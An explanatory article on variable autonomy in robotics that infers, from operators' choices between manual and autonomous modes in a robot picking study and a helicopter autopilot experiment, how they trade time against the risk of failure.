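# Inferring What Operators Optimise When They Choose Manual or Autonomous Execution

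## What is the operator choosing, and what is a hidden objective?

In robotics, variable autonomy means that a person, the operator, can change how much of a task the machine carries out by itself. A robot arm picking a particular object off a table, for instance, must find the object, turn its gripper to line up with it, and grasp it. The operator can leave each step to the software or do it through a screen and a joystick, for example by pointing at the object in the camera image or twisting the stick until a line on the screen matches the object's angle. The software is often quicker, but it sometimes picks the wrong object or drops the right one, and an operator who has just watched it drop something may well handle the next object manually.

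Operators rarely say what they are trading off when they choose between manual and autonomous execution. In *Variable autonomy assignment algorithms for human-robot interactions*, Robinson (2021) at the University of Louisville had people choose the settings of a picking robot to try to identify the "objective function the operators are intuiting". An objective function is a rule that gives each option a single number, which the chooser tries to make as small as possible. Many authors call it a cost function when smaller is better. The operator's objective function is hidden because the operator never writes it down, and perhaps could not.

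### Plans and levels

Each step of the task, called a subtask, can be done in one of two modes. In manual mode the operator does it through an interface, and in autonomous mode the machine does it. Manual mode can still involve some automation. When Robinson's operators steered the arm by joystick, software worked out how each joint had to move to follow their commands.

An autonomy plan lists the mode for every subtask. On the picking robot, the plan "autonomous, manual, autonomous" means the machine finds the object, the operator lines up the gripper and the machine grasps. With two modes per subtask, K subtasks give 2^K possible plans, so three subtasks give eight and ten give 1,024. Operators would struggle to compare that many plans during a job, so designers usually offer a short numbered list of autonomy levels, each of which selects one plan.

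Robinson built his list by ranking the subtasks by how often the machine fails at them. At the first level the operator does everything. The next level hands over the subtask at which the machine is most reliable, the one after that hands over the two most reliable, and so on until the machine does everything. K subtasks therefore give K+1 levels, so with three subtasks the list has four levels and leaves out four of the eight possible plans. If the machine is best at grasping and worst at finding, for example, no level lets it find the object while the operator grasps. An operator who prefers that plan cannot show it, which limits what anyone can learn by watching.

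The level numbers are easy to misread. In Robinson's picking test, level 1 was full autonomy and higher levels involved the operator, but in his later planner, level 0 is fully manual and higher levels are more autonomous. The number of manual subtasks doesn't identify the plan either, since there are ten ways to make three of five subtasks manual (the dissertation mistakenly gives 125). Researchers also disagree about what a level measures. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, point out that some researchers use autonomy to mean what a robot is capable of, whereas the well-known scale of the engineer Thomas Sheridan describes a relationship in which someone starts, stops or interrupts the machine's behaviour. An operator who changes the level changes only this relationship and leaves the robot's capabilities the same.

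Step-by-step plans of this kind also exist outside the laboratory. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, wrote software that lets a person set each step of a spacecraft procedure to manual, automated or "consent", where the software acts once a person has approved. The person can change the settings until just before the procedure runs, but some steps lack the sensors that automation would need, and flight rules reserve others for people. The team tried the software on a simulated fault in the International Space Station's power system. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) uses four settings, in which the machine does not act, acts only after approval, acts under supervision, or acts alone. Two modes are therefore a simplification, but the same logic applies to a choice among three or four.

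### Traded and shared control

An operator who picks a mode for each subtask is using traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) takes the term from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who distinguished trading, in which a human and a computer work on the same task at different times, from sharing, in which they work on it at the same time. Adaptive cruise control is an example of trading, because it keeps the distance to the car in front until the driver takes over the pedals. A steering wheel that nudges the driver's hands towards the middle of the lane is an example of sharing. A driver can use both at once, so a label that fits one part of a task need not fit the whole. De Winter and colleagues add that writers often use "shared control" for any system in which imperfect automation needs a human, although many of these systems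 use traded control.

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a common way to represent how control is divided between human and robot, using a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the human has full control, at 1 the robot does, and values in between blend the two. Traded control uses only 0 and 1.

Papanikolopoulos and Khosla (1992), in *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control*, ran all the variants on one robot arm that followed a target with a camera. In their shared mode, the human and the software moved the arm at the same time, each controlling different directions of movement. The choice between human and software control matters because each had an advantage. The software tracked better than the human in some directions, while the human could compensate quickly when the tracking failed, which the software could not do.

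Whether traded or shared control works better seems to depend on the task. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) reports similar outcomes for the two on a telepresence robot, while de Winter and colleagues conclude their debate by favouring shared control in surroundings of medium complexity and traded control in simple ones. Traded control has a practical advantage for inferring an objective, though, because each handover is a separate decision that an observer can log, together with the alternative the operator turned down. Shared control blends two steering forces, so there is no equivalent separate decision to log.

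### What it means to optimise an objective

Operators optimise an objective when they choose the available option that scores best on it, or close to best. They can do this without any arithmetic, just as a shopper minimises waiting time by joining the queue that looks fastest.

For any single choice, someone can invent a cost function that makes it the best one by giving the chosen option the lowest value. The claim that an operator is optimising an objective therefore has content only when one fixed objective accounts for many choices, including choices in conditions the observer had not seen when writing the objective down.

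The simplest objective with some content has two terms:

cost = time + failure price × probability of failure

The failure penalty is the number of seconds the operator would spend to avoid one certain failure. It expresses risk in seconds, so a slow, safe option can be compared with a quick, risky one. Suppose an operator must decide how to line up the gripper with an awkward object, and the two modes perform as follows (the numbers are invented).

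| Mode | Time | Probability of failure | Cost if failure price is 100 s | Cost if 200 s | Cost if 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 50 s | 2% | 52 s | 54 s | 56 s |
| Autonomous | 30 s | 12% | 42 s | 54 s | 66 s |

Manual mode takes 20 seconds longer than autonomous mode and lowers the probability of failure by 10 percentage points. In general, the two modes tie when the operator's penalty for a failure, measured in seconds, equals the extra time divided by the reduction in the probability of failure, which here is 20 / 0.1 = 200 seconds. If an operator minimises expected time plus the expected penalty for failure, choosing manual mode implies a penalty of at least 200 seconds, and choosing autonomous mode implies a penalty of at most 200 seconds.

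A single choice therefore gives only a lower or upper bound on the weight the operator gives to risk relative to time. Narrowing the range takes further choices with different times and risks. If one mode is both quicker and safer, the formula favours it at any weight, so picking it reveals nothing about that weight. If the operator picks the other mode, either the formula leaves something out or the operator sees the options differently from the observer.

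Over a whole plan, times add up, but chances of success multiply if the subtasks fail independently. Three subtasks that fail 2%, 5% and 5% of the time give a plan that fails 11.6% of the time, slightly less than the sum of 12%. When the risks are small, the operator can therefore consider each subtask separately and lose almost nothing. When the risks are large, the operator has to consider the subtasks together. If the grasp fails half the time, for example, careful alignment prevents only half as many plan failures as it would if the grasp always succeeded, so it is worth less of the operator's time.

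Robinson suggests the time needed to reset the system as one possible reason to avoid failure. Suppose that clearing up and trying again takes 90 seconds. An operator who treats a failure as equivalent to losing 200 seconds or more is then counting it as over twice the time actually lost. The difference may reflect some other consequence, such as a broken object or an annoyed supervisor, or the operator may judge the risks differently.

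### Values, beliefs and the rule that joins them

The floor of 200 seconds was calculated from the table, which the operator has not seen. Suppose she has watched the machine fail a few times in a row and now believes that it fails 22% of the time. She then thinks manual mode reduces the risk of failure by 20 percentage points for the same 20 seconds, so she will choose it if avoiding a failure is worth more than 100 seconds to her. An observer who uses the true figures will still infer a floor of 200 seconds, and so may overestimate how much she wants to avoid failure.

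Her choice so far has depended on what she values, here how many seconds a failure is worth to her, and on what she believes about each mode. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) describes the same difficulty in economics, where observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers commonly get round this by assuming what people expect. Manski recommends measuring expectations instead, by asking people to state them as probabilities.

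Research on automation calls these beliefs trust and self-confidence. Trust is the operator's estimate of how well the automation performs, and self-confidence is the operator's estimate of their own performance by hand. Reliance is the act of using the automation. Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on separating trust from reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems, because someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A log of mode choices records reliance, so any claim about trust based on it is an inference.

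The third ingredient is the decision rule, which turns values and beliefs into an action. One rule is to always choose the option with the lowest loss, counting both time and risk. An operator might instead ignore time and refuse any mode that seems to fail more than one time in ten. That operator would also choose manual from the options in the table, but we couldn't infer the 200-second floor from the choice, because the operator never weighed time against risk. Operators may also stick with the last mode they used or be inconsistent, which is why statisticians use choice models, formulas that turn the options' losses into a probability of choosing each.

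### What operators do, what is best, and what a planner should do

Operators do not necessarily choose well. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) sets out the usual division of models in the psychology of decisions. Descriptive models explain what people do, normative models are standards for judging it, and prescriptive models are designs for improving it. For the picking robot, these models address, respectively, which modes operators choose, which modes would be best for the task, and which modes a planner (a program that assigns modes automatically) should select.

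In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), people operated a robot from a distance and switched between driving it by hand and letting it drive itself. They did worse on the main task when only they could switch than when a controller on the robot did the switching, or when either could. The time the robot spent driving itself did not differ statistically, so the operators' problem was probably the timing of their switches. They also switched far more often than the controller did, and some of those switches look redundant.

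Judging what is best for the task requires a standard independent of the operator's own judgement. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer one for fault detection. It favours whichever of the human or the automation has the better expected value, given how likely each is to miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, how common faults are, and how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone still has to decide how bad each mistake is, and an operator, an employer and a bystander may rate a missed fault differently.

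Baron warns against deriving the standard of rationality from the behaviour being judged. If researchers assume that people are rational and infer from their choices what is rational, they will find that people choose rationally and need no help. It is equally circular to infer a cost function from operators' choices and then praise the operators for minimising it.

There are three practical reasons to want to know the objective anyway. The most modest is that it helps predict the operator's choices when something changes, such as the robot getting a faster gripper or the lighting getting worse, and a tally of past choices no longer applies. If the job and the robot stay the same, the tally is enough.

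Interface designers also need to know why operators take over. Operators who take over because they overestimate the machine's failure rate might change their minds if the screen showed the true rate. If they take over because they care a great deal about avoiding failures, the display will make little difference, and the designer would do better to speed up the manual controls. The mode log could look the same in both cases, so it may not be enough to choose between these changes.

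The most ambitious use is automatic assignment, in which a planner picks the modes. Many such planners minimise a cost that the designer chose. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) describes a system that picks between remote control by a human and autonomous controllers to minimise "the cost of bothering the human operator", and it leaves operators who make mistakes to future work. In the competence-aware planner of 2020, the cost of autonomy can depend on the machine's previous level, so a designer can penalise switching. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) goes further by modelling the operator. Its planner, tested on holding a small drone at the right altitude, estimates from past interventions how likely the human is to override the machine, and takes that into account when it decides who should be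 in control. But this estimate doesn't show why operators override the machine. They could weigh failure heavily, have little trust in the machine, or act from habit.

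## What did the robot picking study find about operators' choices?

Robinson, Wijayasinghe and Popa first presented the picking experiment in a 2019 conference paper, *Quantitative Variable Autonomy Levels for Traded Control in a Pick-and-Place Task*, which concluded that users can "effectively and intuitively select optimal autonomy levels". Robinson's dissertation has the full numbers. The most common choices follow a pattern, but whether they were optimal depends on how many extra seconds are worth spending to avoid a failed pick.

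### Turning many plans into one dial

VAP (Variable Autonomy Planning) is the algorithm behind Robinson's ranked list of autonomy levels. To get the ranking, the designer lets the machine attempt each subtask repeatedly, in roughly the conditions of the real job, and records how often it fails. While the robot works, the operator sets a threshold on the list, much like a dial, and the software checks it before every subtask to decide whether the operator or the machine does it. (The equation and the pseudocode in the dissertation number the dial in opposite directions, but the mechanism is the same.)

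Suppose the machine fails 15% of the time at finding the object, 8% at aligning the gripper and 2% at grasping. The dial has four positions: the operator does nothing, finds the object, finds it and aligns the gripper, or does everything. An operator who settles on the second position accepts the extra work of finding the object but declines that of aligning the gripper. An observer who knows how long each job takes and how much risk it removes can use this single choice to bound how many seconds of work the operator would accept to avoid a failure. The accepted work gives the lower bound, and the declined work gives the upper bound.

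Another reason Robinson built the scale from the machine's failure rates alone is that machines perform repeatably, whereas people differ from one another and conditions change during a job. A ranking that relied on human performance would therefore be much less certain. VAP leaves human performance for the operator to judge by looking at the scene. If operators move the dial when the scene changes, and repeatedly choose the setting that scores best on some measure, that measure is a candidate for their hidden objective.

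He left open what the operators were optimising. He required only that the measure never be negative, that adding subtasks always push it in the same direction, and that a subtask's own value have the same effect whatever plan the subtask belongs to. Time and the probability of success both meet these conditions, so he could learn which mattered more to the operators only from their choices.

### The task and its six settings

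The robot was a Baxter, a two-armed research robot made by Rethink Robotics. It used one arm, with a two-finger gripper and a camera on the wrist, to pick a requested item off a table. The operator could help by giving the object's position in the camera image, choosing the right object from those the software had located, or setting the angle of the gripper. Even in the most manual setting, the robot moved the arm and closed the gripper itself.

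Robinson offered six settings, from full autonomy (setting 1) to the operator giving both the position and the angle (setting 6). These don't form the kind of scale VAP describes. In moving from setting 2 to setting 3, for example, the operator hands the position back to the machine and takes over the angle, rather than adding a second manual job. Choosing setting 3 therefore can't put upper and lower bounds on the failure price the way a choice on the dial would.

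The menu did, however, let operators show a preference for combinations that a strict VAP scale would have left out. Its six settings are in effect every sensible combination of three ways to locate the object (the machine finds it, the operator points to it, or the operator identifies it) and two ways to set the angle. An operator who points at the right position doesn't also need to identify the object, because pointing already settles which one the robot should fetch.

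The operators worked in three scenes: a single object, several objects lying apart, and clutter. A trial counted as a failure if the robot missed or dropped the item, or if the software chose the wrong one. In clutter, the gripper could pick up the right item by accident while aiming for another, and Robinson counted that as a failure too.

He also deliberately chose a fairly crude method of object recognition, so that the robot would fail often enough to make human help sometimes worthwhile. It is therefore not very surprising that some human involvement reduced failures. The kind of help people chose to give, and when they gave it, is more informative.

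The dissertation reports 15 participants in one passage and 12 in another, but only 12 fits the trial counts. Each participant did six trials at fixed settings, for a total of 72, or four for each of the 18 combinations of setting and scene. Each also did two trials in which they chose the setting themselves, for a total of 24, or eight per scene. With only two such trials, no participant could choose a setting in all three scenes, so any comparison between scenes is partly a comparison between different people.

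The published failure rates go up in steps of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 picks for each combination, several in each of the four trials. With only one pick per trial, the possible rates would be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

### What the operators preferred

In the trials with fixed settings, Robinson measured these average completion times and failure rates:

| Setting | What the operator sets | Single object | Several objects | Clutter |
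|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 32 s, 10% | 34 s, 10% | 29 s, 45% |
| 2 | Position | 58 s, 5% | 64 s, 10% | 51 s, 20% |
| 3 | Angle | 56 s, 0% | 49 s, 0% | 56 s, 10% |
| 4 | Object | 55 s, 5% | 59 s, 5% | 55 s, 15% |
| 5 | Object and angle | 56 s, 0% | 65 s, 0% | 52 s, 5% |
| 6 | Position and angle | 61 s, 0% | 58 s, 0% | 61 s, 5% |

Involving the operator at all raised the average time from 32 seconds to 57. How the operator was involved made much less difference. Setting 5 requires more input than setting 3 but was four seconds quicker in clutter, and differences of that size could easily be noise. Robinson's figures for the spread of times in settings 2 to 6 range from 2.2 to 10.9. He labels them variances but discusses them as seconds, and on his reading many of the gaps between these settings are no larger than the spread.

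Failures depended mostly on who set the angle. When the operator set it, the failure rate was zero in the two easier scenes and 5% to 10% in clutter. When the machine set it, the rate was 5% to 10% in the easier scenes and 15% to 45% in clutter.

When operators could choose the setting, they mostly chose setting 3 for a single object and for several objects, and setting 5 in clutter. They averaged 50, 46 and 51 seconds per item in the three scenes, with failure rates of 0%, 0% and 5%. Robinson points out that these settings also did best in the fixed trials, and concludes that operators are good judges of how much autonomy to use.

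That conclusion depends on how he ranked the fixed trials, which was by lowest failure rate and then by speed. If he had ranked them by speed first, full autonomy would have come first in every scene and the same operators would have seemed poor judges. The agreement is evidence about which ranking the operators' choices resemble, but it can't also be evidence that the ranking is right, which is the circularity Baron warned about.

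Operators were also a little quicker when they chose the setting than they had been at the same setting in the fixed trials, for example 50 seconds against 56 with a single object. Robinson couldn't say whether this was a real effect. (He also reports that free choice was only 5% slower than full autonomy, but by his own tables it took about 55% longer.)

Practice may account for some of the gain. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, cite an earlier experiment in which people showed learning effects over five trials of picking and placing objects by remote control. In pilot tests for a later picking experiment, Robinson also noticed that people did poorly on their first runs but came close to their long-run performance on their third. He says that his earlier experiments included at least one familiarisation trial, but he does not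 say whether the fixed trials came before the free ones. If they did, operators had tried some of the settings and seen some of the failures before they chose. Their choices would then show what people do after a short trial period, and calling them intuitive would be slightly misleading.

Another possible explanation, which matters more for the hidden objective, is that operators' choices varied within a scene. Robinson reports only the most common choice in each scene. With a single object, six trials at setting 3 and two at full autonomy would average exactly 50 seconds. Operators could therefore have chosen full autonomy in a quarter of trials without changing the most common choice, and those who did would have been trading speed against failure quite differently from the majority. We can't tell whether this happened without the individual choices, so anything inferred from the most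 common ones describes at most a typical operator.

### How much a failure must have been worth

The simple objective with two terms, time and risk, can reproduce all three favourites, provided that the failure price is high enough. With a single object, setting 3 took 24 seconds longer than full autonomy and lowered the failure rate by 10 percentage points. It has the lower cost only if a failure is worth at least 24 / 0.1 = 240 seconds. The same calculation for each scene gives:

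| Scene | Favoured setting | Extra time compared with full autonomy | Reduction in failure rate | Lowest failure price that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 24 s | 10 points | 240 s |
| Several objects | 3 | 15 s | 10 points | 150 s |
| Clutter | 5 | 23 s | 40 points | 58 s |

Comparisons with the other settings do not set a stricter limit. With a single object, the closest alternative to setting 3 is setting 4, which was one second quicker but failed 5% of the time. It would be the better choice only for someone who considered a failure equivalent to a delay of less than 20 seconds. An operator who made all three favoured choices, and who always gave failures the same weight, must therefore have considered a failure equivalent to a delay of 240 seconds or more.

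A four-minute penalty for a failed pick is large when another attempt takes about one minute. The penalty could also be far higher, because the choices set no upper limit. They would set one only if operators had accepted a greater risk of failure to save time, but the setting they favoured always had the lowest available failure rate or tied for it. An operator who cared only about avoiding failures, and used speed just to break ties, would have made the same choices as one who applied a four-minute penalty.

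The 240-second figure is also much less certain than it looks. If there were 20 picks for each combination, the 10% failure rate of full autonomy with a single object comes from two failures. The usual 95% confidence interval for two failures in 20 runs from about 1% to 32%. Across that range, the lowest penalty per failure that fits the operators' choices could be anything from about 75 seconds to half an hour. This calculation also assumes that setting 3 never fails, but a setting that fails 14% of the time would still complete 20 picks without a failure about one time in 20. If the two settings were equally reliable, both failures would occur under full autonomy by chance about a quarter of the time.

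The evidence from clutter is much firmer. There were nine failures in 20 against one, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred experiments. But this comparison gives a weaker bound, because almost anyone would give up 23 seconds for so large a reduction in failures. A cautious reader might accept that operators valued avoiding a failure at about a minute and treat the four-minute figure as suggestive.

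Practice would lower the bound somewhat. If experienced operators needed 50 seconds with setting 3 instead of 56, the single-object bound would fall to 180 seconds. Mistaken beliefs could lower it further. Someone who had watched full autonomy fail in one pick out of four, and expected that rate to continue, would prefer setting 3 if avoiding a failure was worth more than 96 seconds to them.

### Robinson's own descriptions of the objective

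Robinson gives several descriptions of what the operators were optimising, and not all of them are equivalent. In the chapter on his later planner, VAP+, he writes that operators chose the lowest level of error "that would not increase execution time". But every favoured setting took 15 to 24 seconds longer than full autonomy. His description is accurate only if we exclude full autonomy and treat the other five settings as about equally slow.

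His concluding chapter says operators chose the setting with "the lowest in-class error rate at the highest net speed". This is the failures-first rule, and it fits all three favourites. Taken literally, the rule is extreme, since an operator following it would accept an extra hour of work to reduce the probability of failure from 1% to 0.9%. Nobody in the experiment faced a choice like that, so the results can't show whether operators would follow the rule that far.

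He also calls the choices Pareto optimal, an economics term for settings that no other setting beats on one measure without being worse on the other. By the averages in the table, nine of the 18 combinations of setting and scene qualify, including full autonomy in every scene, because no setting was quicker. An operator who always chose full autonomy would therefore also have made Pareto optimal choices. Pareto optimality doesn't show how much weight the operators gave to time and how much to failure, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

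Which description is right matters because VAP+ minimises an expected cost, so it will choose a plan with more expected failures if that plan saves enough time. An operator who always puts avoiding failures first would never do so.

### Could operators simply have been saving time?

Failures waste time, so even an operator who cared only about finishing quickly would have some reason to avoid them. If the operator can try again immediately after a failed pick, the expected time until a pick succeeds is the time per attempt divided by the probability of success. With a single object, this is 32 / 0.9 = 35.6 seconds for full autonomy, compared with 56 seconds for setting 3. Over an hour, full autonomy would produce about 101 successful picks and 11 failures, and setting 3 about 64 successful picks and no failures. Operators who preferred setting 3 were giving up 37 successful picks an hour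 to avoid 11 failed ones.

Full autonomy is also faster with several objects, at 37.8 seconds per success against 49. The two options are close only in clutter, where full autonomy needs 52.7 seconds and setting 5 needs 54.7. Saving time, with no added penalty for retries, therefore doesn't explain the operators' favourite setting in any of the scenes.

However, retrying usually means spending time resetting the system. If a reset took 184 seconds, full autonomy and setting 3 would have the same expected time for a single object, and if it took longer, setting 3 would be faster. (Adding the 56 seconds of the next attempt gives 240 seconds, which is the earlier bound in another form.) Robinson doesn't report how long a reset took. Three minutes seems long for putting one object back on a table, so the operators probably disliked failures for some reason beyond the delay.

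Psychologists have found similar caution in much quicker tasks, where people make a series of simple perceptual judgements and can trade speed for accuracy. The natural benchmark there is the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time, which corresponds to successful picks per hour. According to *Of monkeys and men*, some participants favoured accuracy more than this benchmark warrants, at least before they knew the task well, and people may be maximising a mixture of reward rate and accuracy. That mixture is close to an objective that combines time with a penalty for failure.

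*Optimal or not; depends on the task* reports an experiment that added a long delay after each wrong answer, which makes caution more worthwhile. Participants were still too cautious at first, but in the second half of the experiment their average was about right. Individuals varied widely, and as many were too hasty as too careful. Robinson's operators had only a few trials each, so they may have been in this overcautious early stage, and a high penalty for failure inferred from their choices might shrink with practice.

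Operators' choices also depend on what the experimenter asks for. *Time-varying decision boundaries* points out that many experimenters tell people only to be as fast and accurate as possible, which leaves it unclear what they are optimising, and that some participants may respond by putting accuracy first. Robinson describes no payment for speed and no penalty for failure, and he does not report how he told operators to balance the two. Operators may have treated a successful pick as the goal and speed as an extra. If so, the heavy weight they gave to failure would be specific to this experiment, and the same people might choose differently in a warehouse that paid them by the item.

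### The tie between settings 3 and 5

With a single object, settings 3 and 5 have the same average time and the same failure rate, so no combination of time and failure can explain why operators preferred setting 3. One difference is that operators specify only the angle in setting 3, but must also select the object in setting 5. They may have preferred setting 3 to save effort.

People do avoid mental effort in other experiments, but not always. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 participants chose repeatedly between an easier and a harder version of a number task, and picked the easier version 65% of the time. They were also slightly more accurate on the easier version (95% against 93%), so a few of those choices may have been attempts to avoid mistakes. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*,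 people choosing between two similar levels of difficulty were fairly indifferent, and some preferred the harder one. One more joystick input is a small difference in effort, so it might decide between otherwise equal options but would be unlikely to outweigh much else.

The preference for setting 3 can also be explained without effort. When there is only one object on the table, it seems silly to tell the robot which one to pick. The average times are also given in whole seconds and come from a handful of trials, so they may hide a small real difference in speed. The scene with several objects can't show whether effort mattered, because setting 3 was 16 seconds quicker than setting 5 there, and speed alone was a reason to prefer it.

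If effort did matter to operators, they must have treated a failure as equivalent to losing even more time, because full autonomy requires no input. Suppose an operator regards each manual input as equivalent to losing another five seconds. With a single object, setting 3 is then equivalent to losing 29 seconds more than with full autonomy, so an operator who chooses it must regard a failure as at least as bad as losing 290 seconds.

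In clutter, the operators accepted the extra input and switched to setting 5. This is weak evidence of how they weigh time against failure, because setting 5 was both faster and less likely to fail than setting 3 there. Only a strong dislike of the extra input would have been a reason to choose setting 3. If a failure is counted as 300 seconds, identifying the object had a benefit equal to 19 seconds. Robinson treats the switch as evidence that people adapt well to harder conditions, which it may be.

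A much simpler rule also reproduces the three favourites: the operator sets the angle and, in clutter, also identifies the object. An operator could arrive at this rule by noticing which steps the machine tended to get wrong and taking those over, without comparing total time with total risk. Such an operator would keep setting the angle even if the joystick became very slow, whereas one minimising time plus a fixed penalty for failure would eventually let the machine do it.

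## When is it optimal to leave automation unused?

Robinson observed operators' choices and then looked for an objective that fitted them. Researchers can instead assume an objective, compute the choices that would best serve it, and check whether people make them. Kirlik (1991) took this approach at the Georgia Institute of Technology in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, after an experiment in which nobody used an autopilot as its designers had intended. He concluded that many of the pilots may have been right not to. Kirlik (1993) published the analysis as a journal article under the same title, adding a subtitle about why an aid "can (and should) go unused".

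### The helicopter experiment

Each participant flew a simulated scout helicopter over 100 square miles of partly forested country in 30-minute sessions, scoring points by finding cargo and engaging enemy craft. They also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. Most of these editing tasks were routine, but some were responses to emergencies, and a slow response made the crew more likely to lose a friendly helicopter for the rest of the mission.

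The pilot could fly the scout helicopter with a joystick or hand it to the autopilot, which steered around the trees. To engage the autopilot, the pilot moved a cursor to a destination on a map and pressed a button, which took 5 to 10 seconds. Disengaging it took about one second. The autopilot's top speed was 75% of the manual top speed, and it burned more fuel. If the pilot typed without engaging the autopilot, the helicopter coasted safely to a stop at the same altitude and made no progress until the pilot returned to the joystick.

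The designers expected pilots to engage the autopilot before each editing job and take over again afterwards, so that they would get the speed of manual flight when they were free and still make some progress when they were busy. This strategy was relevant only to the five one-person crews, because the other crews had a second person to do the typing. None of the five followed it. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one almost never did. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to be on autopilot while typing than at other times.

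### How long must an interruption be?

A simplified calculation shows why pilots might leave the autopilot off. Suppose engaging it takes 7.5 seconds, during which the helicopter makes no progress but could otherwise have flown at top speed. The autopilot then flies at 75% of top speed while the pilot types, so a typing job lasting L seconds yields the equivalent of 0.75 × L seconds of full-speed flight. This equals the 7.5 seconds lost when L is 7.5 / 0.75 = 10 seconds, so for shorter jobs the helicopter makes more progress if the pilot leaves the autopilot off.

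Engaging the autopilot is therefore worthwhile only for interruptions longer than 10 seconds. The editing jobs lasted between 5 and 15 seconds. By engaging the autopilot, the pilot gains the equivalent of 3.75 seconds of full-speed flight on a 15-second job and loses the same amount on a 5-second job.

This calculation leaves out several factors, most of which make the autopilot less attractive. Disengaging it takes another second, which raises the break-even point to 11.3 seconds. Kirlik estimated that, with fuel included, the best possible manual flying was worth about twice as much per second as the autopilot's, which would raise the break-even point to 15 seconds before counting the time to disengage. The calculation also ignores any harm from starting an urgent message 7.5 seconds late. On the other hand, few pilots fly at top speed all the time, and a slower pilot gives up less by engaging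 the autopilot. A pilot who expects another interruption soon could also leave the autopilot on and avoid spending the time to engage it again.

### Kirlik's model

Kirlik combined these factors in a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation the chooser faces next. His model has four states, because the helicopter is on either manual or autopilot and an editing job either is or isn't waiting. In every state, the pilot can choose manual or autopilot. The state and the choice together determine how long the state lasts on average, how many points per second the pilot earns during it, and which state follows.

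| State | If the pilot chooses autopilot | If the pilot chooses manual |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, no editing job | Spends E seconds engaging it, earning 0 | Flies for 40 s on average, earning M per second |
| Autopilot, no editing job | Stays on autopilot for 40 s on average, earning 1 per second | Spends 1 s disengaging it, earning 0 |
| Manual, editing job waiting | Spends E seconds engaging it, losing P per second | Types for 10 s on average, earning 0 |
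| Autopilot, editing job waiting | Types for 10 s on average, earning 1 per second | Spends 1 s disengaging it, earning 0 |

The unit of reward is what the autopilot earns in one second. M is the reward for a second of manual flight in that unit, so M = 1.4 means the pilot earns 40% more per second than the autopilot. P is the penalty for each second that an editing job has to wait. The six parameters are E, M, P, the time to disengage, the average length of an editing job and the average gap between jobs. Kirlik fixed the last three at values close to those in the experiment (1, 10 and 40 seconds) and varied the others.

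A policy specifies one action for each of the four states, so there are 2^4 = 16 policies. Kirlik found the best one with an algorithm that starts from any policy, computes its long-run average reward, changes the action in any state where another would do better, and repeats until no action changes. Four policies were each best somewhere in the range he examined: always using the autopilot, always flying manually, the designers' strategy of using the autopilot only while editing, and flying manually until the first editing job and using the autopilot from then on. The last has the same long-run average as always using the autopilot, since the two differ only at the start.

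The averages of the other three are simple enough to check by hand. Always using the autopilot earns 1 per second. Always flying manually earns M for 40 seconds out of every 50, or 0.8 × M. The designers' strategy repeats a cycle of flying manually, engaging the autopilot, editing and disengaging, which gives:

average reward = (40 × M + 10 − P × E) / (51 + E)

For a pilot with M = 1.4, always flying manually earns 1.12 per second. The designers' strategy earns:

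| Time to engage (E) | No penalty for delay (P = 0) | P = 2 | P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 4 s | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 8 s | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

Kirlik estimated that engaging the automation really took 8 seconds. At 8 seconds, the designers' strategy only matches manual flight if delays do no harm, and does far worse if they do. With P = 5, Kirlik found that the strategy was best only if engaging took a second or less.

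A very small delay penalty is enough to rule the strategy out. With an 8-second engagement time, the formulas imply that the strategy is never best once P exceeds 0.125, whatever the pilot's skill. At that threshold, the penalty for delaying a message by one second is an eighth of the autopilot's reward per second. Even with no delay penalty, the strategy beats the better of the two single-mode policies by at most 1.7%.

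The remaining choice, between always using the autopilot and never using it, depends on the pilot's skill. Manual flight is better if 0.8 × M is greater than 1, so the pilot must be more than 25% better than the autopilot to make up for standing still a fifth of the time. On speed alone, a pilot who averages 90% of top speed is only 20% better and should leave the autopilot on.

Kirlik concluded that the three crews who kept almost entirely to one mode may have been responding appropriately to a poorly designed system. His explanation for the two crews who mixed modes was more tentative. The map cursor was too coarse to place a destination exactly on a piece of cargo or the home base, and his team noticed informally that these crews tended to fly manually when they had to navigate precisely. They may have flown better than the autopilot near a target and worse elsewhere, in which case it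 would make sense to switch to manual near targets and ignore the editing jobs.

### Mistaking a cost for a dislike

The time and effort needed to set up, start or stop the automation is its engagement cost. An analyst who leaves it out of the objective will attribute its effects to something else, such as a dislike of automation. In the helicopter task, this analyst would see a pilot type for 10 seconds while the helicopter stood still, although the autopilot could have covered the equivalent of 7.5 seconds of full-speed flight. The pilot would seem to be giving up 7.5 seconds of progress to avoid the automation. But engaging the autopilot takes 7.5 seconds, so the two options are equal and the pilot's choice doesn't imply dislike.

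The same omission can inflate a failure price. In the invented gripper example, autonomous mode saved 20 seconds, so turning it down implied a failure price of at least 200 seconds. If the operator also needs 15 seconds to set up autonomous mode, it saves only 5 seconds, and turning it down implies a failure price of at least 50 seconds. This correction probably doesn't apply to Robinson's results, because full autonomy was the only setting that required no input during the pick.

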